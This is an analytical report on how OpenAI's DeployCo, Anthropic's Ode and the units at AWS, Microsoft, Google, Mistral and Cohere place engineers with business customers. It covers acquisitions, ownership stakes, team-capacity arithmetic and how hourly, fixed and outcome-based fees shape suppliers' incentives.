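On launch day, OpenAI announced an agreement to acquire Tomoro, a British firm that builds AI systems for businesses and has worked for Tesco, Virgin Atlantic and the games company Supercell. The deal was to give DeployCo about 150 people, including its first engineers and some "deployment specialists". Tomoro's lawyers, Travers Smith, call it DeployCo's founding acquisition.

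Buying a firm is faster than recruiting 150 people one at a time, and the staff have already worked together. They also bring DeployCo experience with old corporate software, which AI researchers mostly lack. But some of them may leave after the sale, in which case DeployCo will have paid mainly for a name and a list of clients.

OpenAI said in May that the purchase of Tomoro still needed regulatory approval and should close in the coming months, though some reports treated it as complete from the start. According to 赵, the Wall Street Journal was counting Tomoro's engineers as part of DeployCo by the end of July. This suggests, but doesn't confirm, that the deal had closed.

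On 8 July DeployCo agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, for an undisclosed price. *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models* (Dina, 2026) reported that this deal also needed regulatory clearance, and it is unclear whether it has closed. The number of people involved is also uncertain. Axios, which broke the story, reported that Northslope would bring DeployCo's total to "hundreds" of FDEs, while Dina wrote that Northslope alone would add hundreds. Axios's lower count is safer because Dina relied on Axios for the news.

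### Thirty teams and 2,000 businesses

OpenAI's in-house group usually sends teams of at most five people. If DeployCo uses teams of five, Tomoro's 150 people could form 30 teams, provided all of them work on customers' systems. The partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, or about 67 for each team.

If each project takes six months, 30 teams can complete 60 a year and would need 33 years to reach all 2,000 businesses. With Northslope, DeployCo might have about 400 engineers, enough for 80 teams of five. That would cut the time to about 12 years, still more than twice as long as the investors' five-year arrangement. To finish within five years, DeployCo would need about 200 teams, or 1,000 engineers.

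DeployCo could probably afford to hire 1,000 engineers. If each costs $400,000 a year, together they would cost $400 million, a tenth of the starting money. Providing the investors' return would be harder. At $700 million a year, it comes to $700,000 per engineer with 1,000 engineers, or $1.75 million with 400, on top of pay and all other costs. Some of that return could come from a rise in DeployCo's value rather than from fees, but buyers will only pay a high price for the company if they expect high profits later.

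Smaller teams and reusing work would both help. Private equity firms often own several companies in the same industry, so a system that reads utility bills at one might need only small changes at the next. OpenAI lists this kind of learning among the benefits of the partnership. But even if reuse halved the length of every project, the first 30 teams would still need almost 17 years.

DeployCo will have to choose which customers to serve, and accounts of its intended customers differ. Axios described mid-sized companies without the staff to install AI themselves, while Winkelried said DeployCo was for large enterprises. With so few teams, DeployCo has good reason to prefer large customers, where one project can save more money and lead to several others. Many of the 2,000 businesses may therefore never work with a DeployCo engineer.

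DeployCo's customers may get a consultant instead of an OpenAI engineer. Capgemini expects DeployCo to train its staff and work alongside them, and an engineer who trains 20 consultants can reach far more companies than one who builds a single system. Fournier said that even large consultancies struggle to keep up with the technology and that working with OpenAI's engineers helps them do so. He gave no clear answer when The Decoder asked where DeployCo's work ends and the consultants' begins.

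## May to August 2026: Anthropic and private equity firms create Ode

On 4 May 2026, a week before OpenAI launched DeployCo, Anthropic announced a deployment company that it would co-own with investors. Anthropic's main partners were the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. The company had no public name until 15 July, when its owners introduced it as Ode with Anthropic, or Ode for short.

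Ode sells to mid-sized companies. The partners planned to start with both independent businesses and companies that Ode's investors already owned, according to their joint press release, *Anthropic Partners with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman, and Goldman Sachs* (GIC, 2026). Ode's other investors include Apollo, General Atlantic, Leonard Green, Sequoia Capital and GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves.

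### What the $1.5 billion is

Most accounts of Ode mention $1.5 billion, but they differ on what the figure measures. SentiSense's *Blackstone, Anthropic, Hellman & Friedman Launch Ode with Anthropic AI* calls it an investment in one paragraph and a valuation in the next. *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal and calls it committed capital, meaning money promised but not necessarily paid yet.

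The individual contributions show that the $1.5 billion is the amount being invested in Ode. Stocktwits' *IPO-Bound Anthropic Is Reportedly Teaming Up With Blackstone, Goldman Sachs*, also citing the Journal, gives about $300 million each from Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman, and about $150 million from Goldman Sachs, which adds up to $1.05 billion. The other five investors would have to supply the remaining $450 million, an average of $90 million each, which is plausible for smaller partners. The partners didn't announce a valuation for Ode.

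Goldman's smaller contribution may also explain why the partners changed how they describe the firm. In May they called it one of the founders, but by July Hellman & Friedman listed it with the other investors.

### How much of Ode Anthropic owns

If every investor paid the same price and nobody else held shares, Anthropic's $300 million would have bought 20 percent of Ode. The real share could be lower if, for example, the managers also own shares, or higher if Anthropic received extra shares for its name and the staff it lends. OpenAI reportedly put in about one-ninth of DeployCo's starting money and kept a majority, so a lab's cash contribution doesn't determine its share.

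Anthropic could have cleared this up on 26 October, when it filed an S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. The opening pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) cover control of Anthropic itself, which will rest mainly with the company's founders and a trust that elects most of the directors. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the subjects of the 14 material contracts among the filing's 33 exhibits. These include office leases and a chip lease but no agreement about Ode. Anthropic's lawyers may have considered $300 million too small to matter next to a $42 billion financing deal with a chip supplier.

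Anthropic's share, its seats on Ode's board and its accounting treatment of Ode are therefore all unconfirmed. A stake of around 20 percent would normally require Anthropic to use the equity method, which would keep the salaries of Ode's engineers out of Anthropic's costs. But a contract or special voting rights could give Anthropic control, in which case it would have to consolidate Ode. Everything published so far fits a minority stake better. The partners call Ode a standalone company, and none of them has described it as Anthropic's subsidiary.

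### Why the investors joined

Ode's investors can profit from its growth and from its work at businesses they own. Patrick Healy, who runs Hellman & Friedman, mentioned both in GIC's release and put the near-term value to his firm's portfolio companies first.

One of those projects shows why the second kind of profit may be larger. Blackstone owns Chamberlain, which makes garage door openers. Parekh, summarising another Wall Street Journal report, writes that Ode's engineers work there in teams of three on a "digital doorman", a camera system that recognises familiar faces and announces parcels. Chamberlain now expects this business to bring in $500 million a year by 2030, up from at most $160 million in its forecast before the venture.

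That is a company's forecast for a product that has barely started, and Ode's engineers wouldn't be responsible for all of the extra revenue. If they accounted for a tenth of it, their contribution would be $34 million a year. If Ode made a $1 million profit on the project, an owner with a 20 percent stake would have a $200,000 share. Blackstone would have good reason to care much more about Chamberlain's camera business than about Ode's profit.

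### Fractional AI

The partners built Ode around Fractional AI, a small company that made AI systems for businesses. Blackstone had come across Fractional while introducing AI at its own portfolio companies, and the new venture bought it in May. Fractional's founders, Chris Taylor and Eddie Siegel, were its chief executive and chief technology officer and now hold the same jobs at Ode.

Fractional had also been an OpenAI partner for 11 months. It ended that partnership when the sale closed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Blackstone bet the next fortune in AI is implementation*. OpenAI lost a firm that already knew its models. Any lab that uses outside partners runs this risk, since it can spend months training a consultancy's engineers and a rival can then buy the consultancy.

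The purchase also meant that Ode's top managers came from outside Anthropic, whereas DeployCo's technology chief is a former OpenAI engineer who helped found OpenAI's in-house deployment team. Taylor and Siegel have run their own firm and presumably have their own ideas about which projects to accept and how to staff them. Buying the firm probably helped Ode start quickly, since its managers and engineers had already worked together. But with outside managers in charge, Anthropic has to influence Ode's daily work mostly through the people it sends there.

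### Casper Studios and the growth to 160 engineers

On 20 August Ode announced that it had bought the consultancy Casper Studios. Jay Singh, a former LinkedIn manager, founded Casper in 2022. According to Hornstein's *Anthropic’s Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy*, this was Ode's first acquisition since its July launch. It was the second since May, counting Fractional. Ode didn't give a price.

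Casper does simpler work than Ode, and more of it. Dina (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Ode buys the consultancy Casper Studios* that Ode builds custom systems for the hardest problems, while Casper sets up the features of Anthropic's own products for a whole organisation. These features include skills, which are instructions and files that show Claude how to do a particular task, and connectors, which link Claude to other software. A physician network might need Ode to build its authorisation system, but Casper could give its accountants a skill for formatting monthly reports.

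Ode and Casper had already shared customers. At Sphera, a software company, Ode built an internal tool while Casper automated work in customer support, consulting and project planning. According to Ode, this reduced bottlenecks by 70 percent (Millward, 2026, *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios*). The figure is hard to interpret because Ode didn't specify whether a bottleneck meant a queue, a delay or a number of hours.

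Ode had about 100 engineers in July, more than half of whom had founded a startup. By late August, Parekh was reporting a senior engineering team of roughly 160. Casper accounts for little of the increase, since it had only about a dozen technical consultants. Ode was hiring, but adding 50 other engineers in six weeks would be very fast for a firm that wants experienced people. Some of the difference may reflect who was counted. For example, the larger figure might include engineers on loan from Anthropic.

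Ode's growth is limited by the supply of good engineers, not by money. If an engineer costs $400,000 a year, 160 of them cost $64 million a year, and $1.5 billion would pay them for about 23 years. In November, The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reported that private equity firms and labs were still working out how to hire enough engineers for these ventures. A Blackstone executive has compared Ode's engineers to special forces rather than an army. The comparison suits a small expert firm, but it also presents a shortage of engineers favourably.

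Ode may also need some of its engineers to maintain finished projects. Anthropic promised that Ode would support customers "over the long term", whereas OpenAI's in-house team tries to hand its systems over and leave. In teams of three, 160 engineers could form about 53 teams and finish roughly 106 six-month projects a year. If each finished system took up a tenth of a team's time, the first year's projects would occupy about 11 teams, a fifth of the company. The second year's would add nearly as many. Ode would have to keep hiring to take on new customers at the same rate, unless customers learned to maintain the systems themselves.

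Taylor partly addressed this when he told The Information that businesses can meet many of their needs with "the tooling that Anthropic is building on top of their models". If he is right, Ode can leave more of the routine work to Anthropic's product team and write less code that it has to maintain. But as those tools improve, customers will need Ode less, and Anthropic is the only one of Ode's main owners that sells the tools.

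### Anthropic's people inside Ode

Engineers from Anthropic's Applied AI team work alongside Ode's engineers. GIC's release describes engineering and partnership staff from Anthropic as "embedded directly" in Ode's team. The partners haven't said how many people this involves, how long they stay or who pays them. Garvan Doyle, Anthropic's head of forward deployed engineering for the Americas, spoke for the company at Ode's launch, so his group probably supplies at least some of the engineers.

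If an Ode team finds that Claude repeatedly fails to track which patient a long fax refers to, an embedded Anthropic engineer can ask former teammates whether other customers have had the same problem and whether anyone has solved it. An engineer at an ordinary consultancy would have to go through a partner manager. But the embedded engineer isn't available to work with Anthropic's own largest customers.

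Ode also belongs to the Claude Partner Network. If Ode has the same terms as other members, its customers have separate contracts for Claude and for engineering work.

Membership puts Ode in the same programme as its competitors. Anthropic has the consultancies serve large enterprises and Ode serve mid-sized companies, but this division will be hard to maintain because the network also includes much smaller firms that want Ode's customers. Apollo, one of Ode's investors, also has a stake in a competitor. Its funds bought Trace3, an American technology services firm, in 2025, and in August 2026 Trace3 announced its own partnership with Anthropic to plan and build Claude systems for businesses. A manufacturer looking for help with Claude could easily receive bids from both Ode and Trace3.

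### Claude first, with exceptions

Ode's engineers use Claude when it suits the job and otherwise use a rival's model. The Next Web reports that the founders call this approach "Claude-first". Ending Fractional's partnership with OpenAI therefore didn't rule out using OpenAI's models.

Siegel compares the choice of model to choosing a programming language, which matters to a project but takes up little of the effort. This is mostly true of the work described so far, where engineers spend far more time on permissions, old software and tests than on the model. But the choice has a large effect on which lab gets paid afterwards. A customer that sorts a million documents a month will pay a lab for each one as long as the system runs.

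The exceptions are useful to customers. One customer might have to keep certain records on its own computers and need a model it can run there. Another might have a task so simple that a small, cheap model does it just as well. An engineer who could offer only Claude would have to persuade the first customer to change its rules, and would have to let the second overpay.

The partners haven't published a test for when Claude "doesn't suit" a job. Ode's engineers could run the same evals on several models and show the customer the scores and costs, which would be fairly convincing. If they only try another model after Claude fails, they will miss cases where Claude works but a cheaper model would too.

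### Does Ode see unreleased models?

Rodney Zemmel, who heads the Blackstone team that works with its portfolio companies, comes closest to an answer. In a post quoted in The State of AI's *Anthropic Goes All In on Services With the Official Launch of Ode* (2026), he wrote that, thanks to Anthropic, Ode can build "knowing where the models are going". According to the May press release, Ode's engineers would coordinate closely with Anthropic's research and product teams so that customers' systems could change as the models improved.

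Neither statement shows that Ode's engineers can use a model before its release. Knowing where the models are going could mean access to a test version or a briefing on what Anthropic expects to improve. Ode has a commercial reason to make this knowledge sound exclusive, and The State of AI went further, saying that only one services firm could build with that advance knowledge.

This is probably too strong, because Anthropic already lets outside companies try its models early. In Anthropic's *Behind the model launch*, the legal software firm Harvey, the shopping platform Shopify and the coding-tool makers bolt.new and Lovable describe testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Harvey had experienced lawyers try the model on legal tasks and ran it through the firm's own benchmark. None of these companies needed to be part-owned by Anthropic to get access. Ode will probably get early access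 at some point too, and a consultancy with a valuable enough test might also get it.

Embedding Anthropic engineers at Ode makes the question more awkward, because Applied AI's staff test new models before launch and may have used one that their Ode colleagues haven't. For example, an Ode engineer might be about to spend six weeks on code that corrects Claude's mistakes with handwritten forms. An Anthropic engineer on the team might know that the next model reads handwriting well but may not be free to say so. Suggesting that the team leave the handwriting until last would save the customer money, but it would also reveal that the next model is better at reading it.

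### What Ode reports back

Anthropic and its partners have explained what Ode receives much more clearly than what it gives back. "Close coordination" with research and product teams suggests that information moves in both directions, but the announcements contain no example of a fault that Ode found and Anthropic fixed. OpenAI has published such examples from its in-house team, but not yet from DeployCo.

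Ode could show Anthropic where rival models beat Claude, which an in-house team mostly can't do. When Ode's engineers choose a rival's model, they have found a job for which Claude is too expensive, too slow or not good enough. Customers who use only Claude don't produce this kind of evidence. If the engineers wrote an eval to make the choice, Anthropic's researchers could use it to measure how far Claude fell short and to test the next version.

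Whether Anthropic can see the eval depends on contracts that aren't public. The eval might contain the customer's records, and the customer might consider the test itself a trade secret. Ode's managers also have to decide whether to spend paid engineers' time turning one customer's problem into a clear report for Anthropic. Sending such reports to research is part of the job on Anthropic's own Applied AI team, but at Ode it may depend on whether someone from Anthropic happens to be on the project.

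### Ode and DeployCo compared

The table applies the four basic questions about deployment units to both companies.

| Question | Ode | DeployCo |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | Anthropic, Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and six other investors; Anthropic's share is unconfirmed | OpenAI holds a majority and control; 19 outside partners |
| Who pays for it? | Customers, and owners who committed about $1.5 billion, including about $300 million from Anthropic | Customers, and investors who committed more than $4 billion; OpenAI reportedly added $500 million at first |
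| Who directs its engineers? | Ode's managers, led by Fractional's founders, with Anthropic engineers in the team | DeployCo's managers, under OpenAI's control |
| What flows back? | Close coordination promised, but no example in the announcements | Reports on models and tools promised; the published examples come from OpenAI's in-house team |

The two companies differ more in ownership than in daily work. Both send small teams to customers, both grew by buying consultancies, and both get many of their customers through private equity firms. The State of AI points out that these ties make their early growth hard to judge. If Ode beat Accenture to a contract with an independent company, that would be good evidence that customers prefer Ode, but a contract with a company that Ode's shareholders control is much weaker evidence.

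### What Anthropic gains and gives up without control

If Anthropic does hold a minority stake, its clearest gain is that its partners provide most of the money and will bear most of the loss if Ode fails. Anthropic reportedly supplied a fifth of the capital. Its managers also don't have to handle a consulting business's travel, staffing gaps and unhappy clients while they are trying to train models.

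Sharing control may also have made Ode's investors easier to satisfy. DeployCo's investors can't outvote OpenAI, and they reportedly received a guaranteed minimum return. The published figures for Ode don't include a similar guarantee. If no single owner controls Ode, its investors can protect themselves with their votes and have less need for a guarantee from Anthropic.

Customers might also trust a co-owned company a little more, because a firm that its lab doesn't control can more credibly recommend another lab's model, but the name "Ode with Anthropic" weakens this effect.

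In return, Anthropic gives up the final say over which customers Ode serves. For example, Ode might have only one team free and have to choose between a regional hospital group with a difficult problem that would teach Anthropic's researchers a lot and a Blackstone company with a routine problem whose solution would raise its profit next year. If the partners disagreed, Anthropic would have to persuade them, whereas OpenAI could settle such a disagreement at DeployCo itself. If votes are proportional to the reported contributions, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman together have twice as many as Anthropic.

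The owners may also disagree about how much Claude a customer should use. If Ode's customers spend $100 million a year on Claude, Anthropic shares none of that revenue with Ode's other owners. When the customer is a Blackstone company, Blackstone is in effect helping to pay the bill, so it would like Ode's engineers to get the same result with fewer or cheaper calls to the model. The customer would want the same, so Anthropic's lack of control over Ode is probably good for customers in this respect.

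Ode's mistakes could also damage Anthropic's reputation. Anthropic's name is part of Ode's, and in headlines about the Casper purchase, news outlets called the buyer "Anthropic's Ode" and "Anthropic-affiliated". If an Ode system sent hundreds of patients' records to the wrong insurer, most readers would probably associate the error with Anthropic, regardless of how much of Ode it owned.

Anthropic has influence over Ode beyond its votes. It supplies the main model, some of the engineers and half the name, and it could withdraw any of them. Ode presumably reaches Claude through Anthropic's API or a cloud service, like other customers, so Anthropic could cut off its access. OpenAI had fewer options when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India, because Microsoft had its own copy of the model. But cutting off Ode would damage a company in which Anthropic has promised to invest $300 million, and leave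 Ode's customers with systems that no longer work.

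## Mid-2026: how cloud companies and other labs arrange the same work

Amazon, Microsoft and Google already sell computing power and software to most of the large companies that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to reach. In mid-2026 all three expanded their forward deployed engineering without bringing in outside investors. The table gives the basic facts from their announcements and job adverts.

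| Unit | Size | Money announced | Where it sits | Models it installs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Forward Deployed Engineering | "Thousands" of engineers planned | $1 billion | Amazon Web Services | None named |
| Microsoft Frontier Company | 6,000 engineers and industry experts | $2.5 billion | Microsoft's commercial business | OpenAI's, Anthropic's, Microsoft's own and open-source models |
| Google Cloud's FDEs | 59 roles advertised in May | None for its own engineers | Google Cloud's go-to-market team | Gemini |
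| Google DeepMind's FDEs | No figure | No figure | Google DeepMind | Gemini |

### Amazon Web Services

Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced its deployment unit on 30 June 2026. Francessca Vasquez, who runs it, told Channel Dive that it was "a separate business unit within AWS, not a standalone company". The unit took over the staff of AWS's Generative AI Innovation Center, which had built AI systems with customers for three years. The center had grown out of a machine learning lab that AWS set up in 2017.

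Amazon promises "thousands" of engineers, but reports differ on how many the unit starts with. The Next Web's *AWS is spending $1bn to put its engineers inside customers’ offices* (2026) reports thousands, while Constellation Research's *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026) reports hundreds. Bensinger's *Amazon’s AWS commits $1 billion toward new unit for embedded AI engineers* (2026) reports that AWS would reach thousands by hiring and by moving its own staff, so a start in the hundreds seems more likely.

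The $1 billion covers market development funds, cash and credits, and money for partners as well as engineers, according to Constellation Research. If an engineer costs $400,000 a year, even the full sum would pay for only 2,500 of them for one year. Bensinger calls it an initial commitment, and AWS can afford more. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $42.2 billion (Haranas, 2026, *AWS AI Director On Forward Deployed Engineers And Partners’ ‘Clear’ Path Ahead*), so $1 billion is a little over two days' sales.

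AWS sends out teams of five or six engineers, who work with AI agents in 45-day periods. In its launch announcement, AWS promised to cut deployments "from months to days". *AWS Unleashes New FDE Competency To Get Agentic AI Into Production* (Haranas, 2026) reported that by November an AWS vice president expected projects to reach production in 45 to 90 days. That pace would still match or beat that of the best mid-sized companies in the MIT interviews.

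In most projects the engineers plan to build what AWS calls a semantic layer, a map of what the customer's data mean and how they fit together, which AI agents use instead of guessing. At the physician network, it might record that a "visit" in the billing system is the same as an "encounter" in the patient records. Amazon says the customer's own engineers first watch, then help to build and finally run the system alone, with the map stored in the customer's AWS account. The customer would then no longer need AWS's engineers, but would probably find it harder to move to another cloud. The Next Web thinks that tying customers more closely to AWS is part of the purpose.

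Amazon says many of the engineers also build AWS's AI services, so an engineer who finds a gap in AWS's tools for agents might be able to fill it. A fault in a model is harder to deal with. *Peter DeSantis to lead Amazon’s Nova AI organization* (Gülen, 2025) reported that Amazon had put its Nova models into a new organisation under DeSantis, a longtime AWS executive. The other models that AWS sells, including Claude, belong to other companies. An AWS spokesperson told The Next Web that AWS expected to work with the deployment arms of both OpenAI and Anthropic, in which Amazon has invested billions of dollars.

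### Microsoft

Two days after AWS, Microsoft announced Microsoft Frontier Company, a unit within Microsoft. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Its Own Forward Deployed Engineering Unit, the ‘Frontier Company’*, reports that the unit has its own leadership and financial accountability. Her sources described it as a makeover of existing groups, including Microsoft's consulting service and its cloud architects. Tolomia (2026) also reports that most of the staff already worked at Microsoft, which plans to add more.

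Foley found it unclear whether the $2.5 billion was new money or came from existing consulting budgets. Divided among 6,000 people, it comes to about $417,000 each, roughly the cost of employing one person for a year. Microsoft gave no period for the spending. Much of the $2.5 billion may therefore be salaries that Microsoft was already paying.

Frontier Company is part of the commercial side of Microsoft. Judson Althoff, who runs sales, services and support for business customers, wrote in Microsoft's announcement that he had asked Rodrigo Kede Lima to lead it. Kede Lima had been a sales leader in the Americas and Asia, and presumably reports to Althoff. Foley counts salespeople among the 6,000.

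Microsoft hasn't published how many of the 6,000 build systems for customers, which makes the number hard to compare with the 160 engineers at Ode or the 150 people DeployCo expected from Tomoro. Ray Wang, the head of Constellation Research, complains about "fake FDEs", much as Andrusko did.

Microsoft lets customers choose among models. The Decoder reads this as a deliberate contrast with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose deployment companies, it says, install only those labs' models. Ode is a partial exception, since its founders allow other models where Claude doesn't suit the job. The choice matters less to Microsoft because it also sells the computing and software around the model. Microsoft wins customers with free engineering and earns the money back through usage fees, a plan that Lane Shelton, an analyst at Foley's firm, compared to its earlier campaign to move customers to its Azure cloud.

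Suppose Microsoft sends four engineers, each costing $400,000 a year, to work with a customer for six months at no charge. This costs Microsoft $800,000. If the finished system then earns Microsoft $40,000 a month after costs, the company recovers its money in 20 months and profits after that. Shelton warned customers that an embedded engineer's design is also "Microsoft's roadmap being installed as your architecture". Microsoft may be neutral about whose model a customer uses, but it has a strong incentive to favour its own cloud.

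Althoff also promised not to use customers' data to train models "in ways that commoditize what differentiates them". The promise rules out training a model on one bank's methods and selling the result to its competitors, but it seems to allow other kinds of training. Microsoft didn't describe how its engineers would report a model's faults to OpenAI or Anthropic.

Microsoft is under commercial pressure. Estrada and Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s next big bet isn’t on a model*, report that few businesses have fully adopted its AI assistant, Copilot, while the company has spent billions on data centres. Investors also feared that OpenAI and Anthropic would take business from Microsoft's older software, and its shares had fallen about 20 percent in a year. Estrada (2026), in *Microsoft’s Frontier push aims to turn AI spending into measurable returns*, asks whether such units will bring profitable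 growth or simply lengthen the wait for a return.

### Google's two groups of engineers

Google has FDEs in both Google Cloud and Google DeepMind. In May 2026 Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, advertised for engineers to join an AI unit within its go-to-market team, which sells to customers. CIO Dive counted 59 roles, and The Decoder put the planned hiring in the hundreds. Kurian said Google Cloud had employed FDEs before and needed more. Its revenue chief wrote that customers would get more technical help rather than "just an ocean of salespeople".

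Google's *Forward Deployed Engineer, DeepMind* (2026) advertises for engineers to work with the lab's most important outside developers. They test Gemini on a developer's own data, report the results directly to the teams that build the models, and help with launches and serious faults. A summary of a Google Cloud job advert puts more emphasis on getting systems into customers' daily use and improving Google's products, though it also mentions direct access to DeepMind's engineers and researchers.

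Google has divided the work much as OpenAI has between its in-house team and DeployCo, but without creating a new company. Its Cloud engineers can concentrate on customers while DeepMind's concentrate on the model. A Cloud engineer who finds a fault in the model still has to report it to another division, but doesn't have to negotiate a contract to do so.

Google often compares its spending with other companies' deployment budgets, but its best-known figure, $750 million, is for partners. *Google Cloud’s $750M Partner Bet* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Samrah Khan, who manages Google's relations with systems integrators, as saying the money was going "strictly" to them. It pays for trial projects and new software, among other things, and Google trains partners' staff for free. Google's own FDEs also join partners on projects, and Google borrows partners' certified staff when it is short of people.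 *Why Google’s AI FDE Strategy Beats AWS, Microsoft, Anthropic And Others* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Ben Kessler, who runs one of those partners, as calling Google "solely partner-focused", which is an exaggeration because Google also hires its own FDEs.

In September Google Cloud and Accenture announced a joint business group and planned to train up to 1,000 engineers to install Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for businesses, according to *The AI industry's answer to weak returns is consultants* (Stanciuc, 2026). ITPro's *Google Cloud and Accenture launch new business group* reports that staff from both companies will work in the group.

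Google DeepMind has partnerships with Accenture, Bain & Company, BCG, Deloitte and McKinsey. BCG says it will get early access to DeepMind's new models and that its feedback will help improve them. BCG has this promise without being part of a jointly owned company like Ode, whose owners haven't confirmed the same arrangement for its engineers.

Google may eventually need fewer forward deployed engineers. The company says AI can automate some of their work, according to The Information's *Google Says Its AI Can Do the Work of Forward Deployed Engineers*. It has a commercial interest in this claim because it wants to sell that AI.

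### Mistral and Cohere

Smaller labs have to do this work without a large cloud business to pay for it. Mistral, a French lab founded in 2023, and Cohere, a Canadian lab founded in 2019, let customers run models on their own computers. This appeals to banks and governments that can't send sensitive data to an outside service, but it takes more installation work than an API. In April 2025 the shipping company CMA CGM agreed to pay Mistral €100 million over five years, in a deal that placed Mistral staff at CMA CGM's headquarters in Marseille.

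Both labs employ such engineers directly. The engineers' projects can include changing the model itself, which brings customer work close to research. For example, Cohere worked with the Japanese technology company Fujitsu on Takane, a version of Cohere's model for Japanese businesses. A lab that adapts a model for one customer may learn how to adapt it for the next, but it also has another version to maintain.

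Neither lab has published the share of its revenue that comes from services. The nearest figure is from May 2025, when Reuters reported that private deployments made up about 85 percent of Cohere's business, with profit margins of about 80 percent. Private deployment means running the model on computers the customer controls, so the figure includes licence fees as well as engineering. Customers were probably paying mostly for the model, because salaries would have used up much more of the revenue if Cohere had mainly been selling its engineers' time.

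### Why some companies kept the work inside

The best-supported explanation for why the cloud companies kept this work in-house is that they already had the staff. AWS started with its innovation centre, Microsoft with its consultants and architects, and Google Cloud with FDEs it already employed. DeployCo and Ode, by contrast, had to buy firms to get started. This explanation is an inference, because none of the cloud companies has said that it considered and rejected a separate company. But moving thousands of employees to a new company would have been a lot of trouble for little obvious benefit.

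The cloud companies also had the cash to fund their units themselves. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon is funding the AWS unit alone. Khan doubted that Anthropic and other new AI companies had the money or scale to match Google. He works for a competitor, but Anthropic itself gave investors' capital as one reason for creating Ode. Lack of cash explains DeployCo less well, since OpenAI could raise money more cheaply elsewhere.

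OpenAI and Anthropic turned to private equity firms for introductions to customers, whereas AWS, Microsoft and Google already had salespeople visiting thousands of businesses. Even so, The Decoder reported in May that Google was talking to Blackstone, KKR and EQT about giving their portfolio companies access to its models. Such a deal would not require Google to sell the private equity firms part of its engineering business.

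Ownership of the model is a weaker explanation, because it doesn't seem to decide who employs the engineers. Google, Mistral and Cohere use their own employees to install their own models, and AWS and Microsoft use their own employees to install other companies' models. Ownership does affect how easily an engineer can get a model fixed.

Who collects the fees after the engineers leave probably matters more. Microsoft can give away engineering because it keeps the later cloud income. Ode's outside investors get no share of the revenue from Claude, so they have little reason to let Ode work for free unless they own the customer. This explanation is inferred from Ode's ownership and Shelton's account of Microsoft's plan, and no company has given it publicly.

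Another theory is that labs want to keep low-margin services out of their accounts before selling shares to the public, though this too is an inference. It fits Anthropic, which probably doesn't have to consolidate Ode, but not OpenAI, which controls DeployCo and would normally have to consolidate it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have less reason to do this, because they have been listed for years and their deployment budgets are small compared with their sales.

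### Is a separate company necessary?

A company doesn't need a separate firm to place engineers with customers. Microsoft has announced a far larger group than either lab's deployment company, and Google has separated learning from customer service within one business. These examples don't show that internal units do better work, because the AWS and Microsoft units are only five months old and most evidence of their success comes from the companies themselves and customers they selected.

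A separate company is most useful to a lab that needs investors' money and introductions to grow faster than it can hire. Google's talks suggest a lab might get the introductions through an ordinary supply agreement. It would then have to pay for the engineers itself, but it would control them and keep all of the profit.

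## Autumn 2026: prices, first results and commercial incentives

Microsoft can afford to provide engineering for free because customers keep paying for its cloud. Ode and DeployCo have to charge for engineering because their outside investors expect to profit from the engineering itself. How customers pay also affects the engineers' incentives.

In November 2026 The Information reported on Ode's fees. According to Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026), a French summary of that report, Ode works with several dozen companies. Most pay it a fixed fee to build and launch a custom AI tool. They own the finished software and can use or resell it without paying a royalty. Fewer than 10 percent pay a performance bonus, and Ode wants to raise that share. AI agents write Le Fil IA's summaries and nobody reads them before publication, so some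 details may be wrong, but The Information's own headline confirms that Ode is pushing to get paid for results.

Ode's investors own about half of its clients, and Blackstone alone owns at least six. The Blackstone-owned clients, including the accounting firm Citrin Cooperman, all pay fixed fees.

OpenAI hasn't published DeployCo's prices, and the Wall Street Journal report that 赵 summarises covers its funding, engineers and choice of customers but not its fees. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether customers pay by the day, by the project or by the result, or whether OpenAI discounts the engineering for those who promise to buy more of its models. DeployCo has a reason to charge high fees because its investors are reportedly due a minimum return, though OpenAI's income from model usage is a reason to keep them lower.

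### Hourly, fixed and outcome-based fees

Suppose a company pays $1 to process each of a million documents a year, and a supplier expects to build a system that does it for 8 cents. Two engineers, each costing $400,000 a year, should need six months, which costs the supplier $400,000. The supplier could charge in one of these ways:

- $300 an hour, which comes to $600,000 for the expected 2,000 hours.
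- A fixed fee of $600,000.
- An outcome-based fee, meaning one that depends on a measured result. Here it is $200,000 plus half of the first year's savings. If the system works, the savings are $920,000 and the total fee is $660,000.

The table gives the supplier's profit or loss in this made-up case.

| Fee | Work goes as planned | Engineers need half the time | Engineers need twice the time | System works, but staff don't use it |
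|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | $200,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Fixed | $200,000 | $400,000 | −$200,000 | $200,000 |
| Outcome-based | $260,000 | $460,000 | −$140,000 | −$200,000 |

Suppliers that charge by the hour earn more when they work slowly, as do consultancies that bill by the day. Eddie Siegel, Ode's technology chief, made the same point on the Latent Space podcast on 4 December, as Neely reported in *The billable hour has a Claude Code problem* (2026). Hourly billing still makes sense when nobody can specify the work in advance. An engineer billed by the hour who finds ten years of duplicate records in the customer's database can clean them up without first renegotiating the contract.

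With a fixed fee, the supplier keeps whatever it saves by working faster. It also has a reason to build the least the contract allows and to leave the duplicate records out of the contract. Under both methods, the supplier gets paid in full even if staff don't use the system.

Only the outcome-based fee gives the supplier a reason to improve whatever the contract measures, which may differ from what the customer wants. For example, a system that approves every document in two seconds would be very cheap per document, so the contract would have to measure mistakes as well as costs.

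Labs normally charge a customer a little each time its software calls the model. This gives a lab a strong reason to build something people use every day. It also means the lab earns more from a wasteful system, such as one that calls the model five times per document when one call would do.

### Why so few customers pay for results

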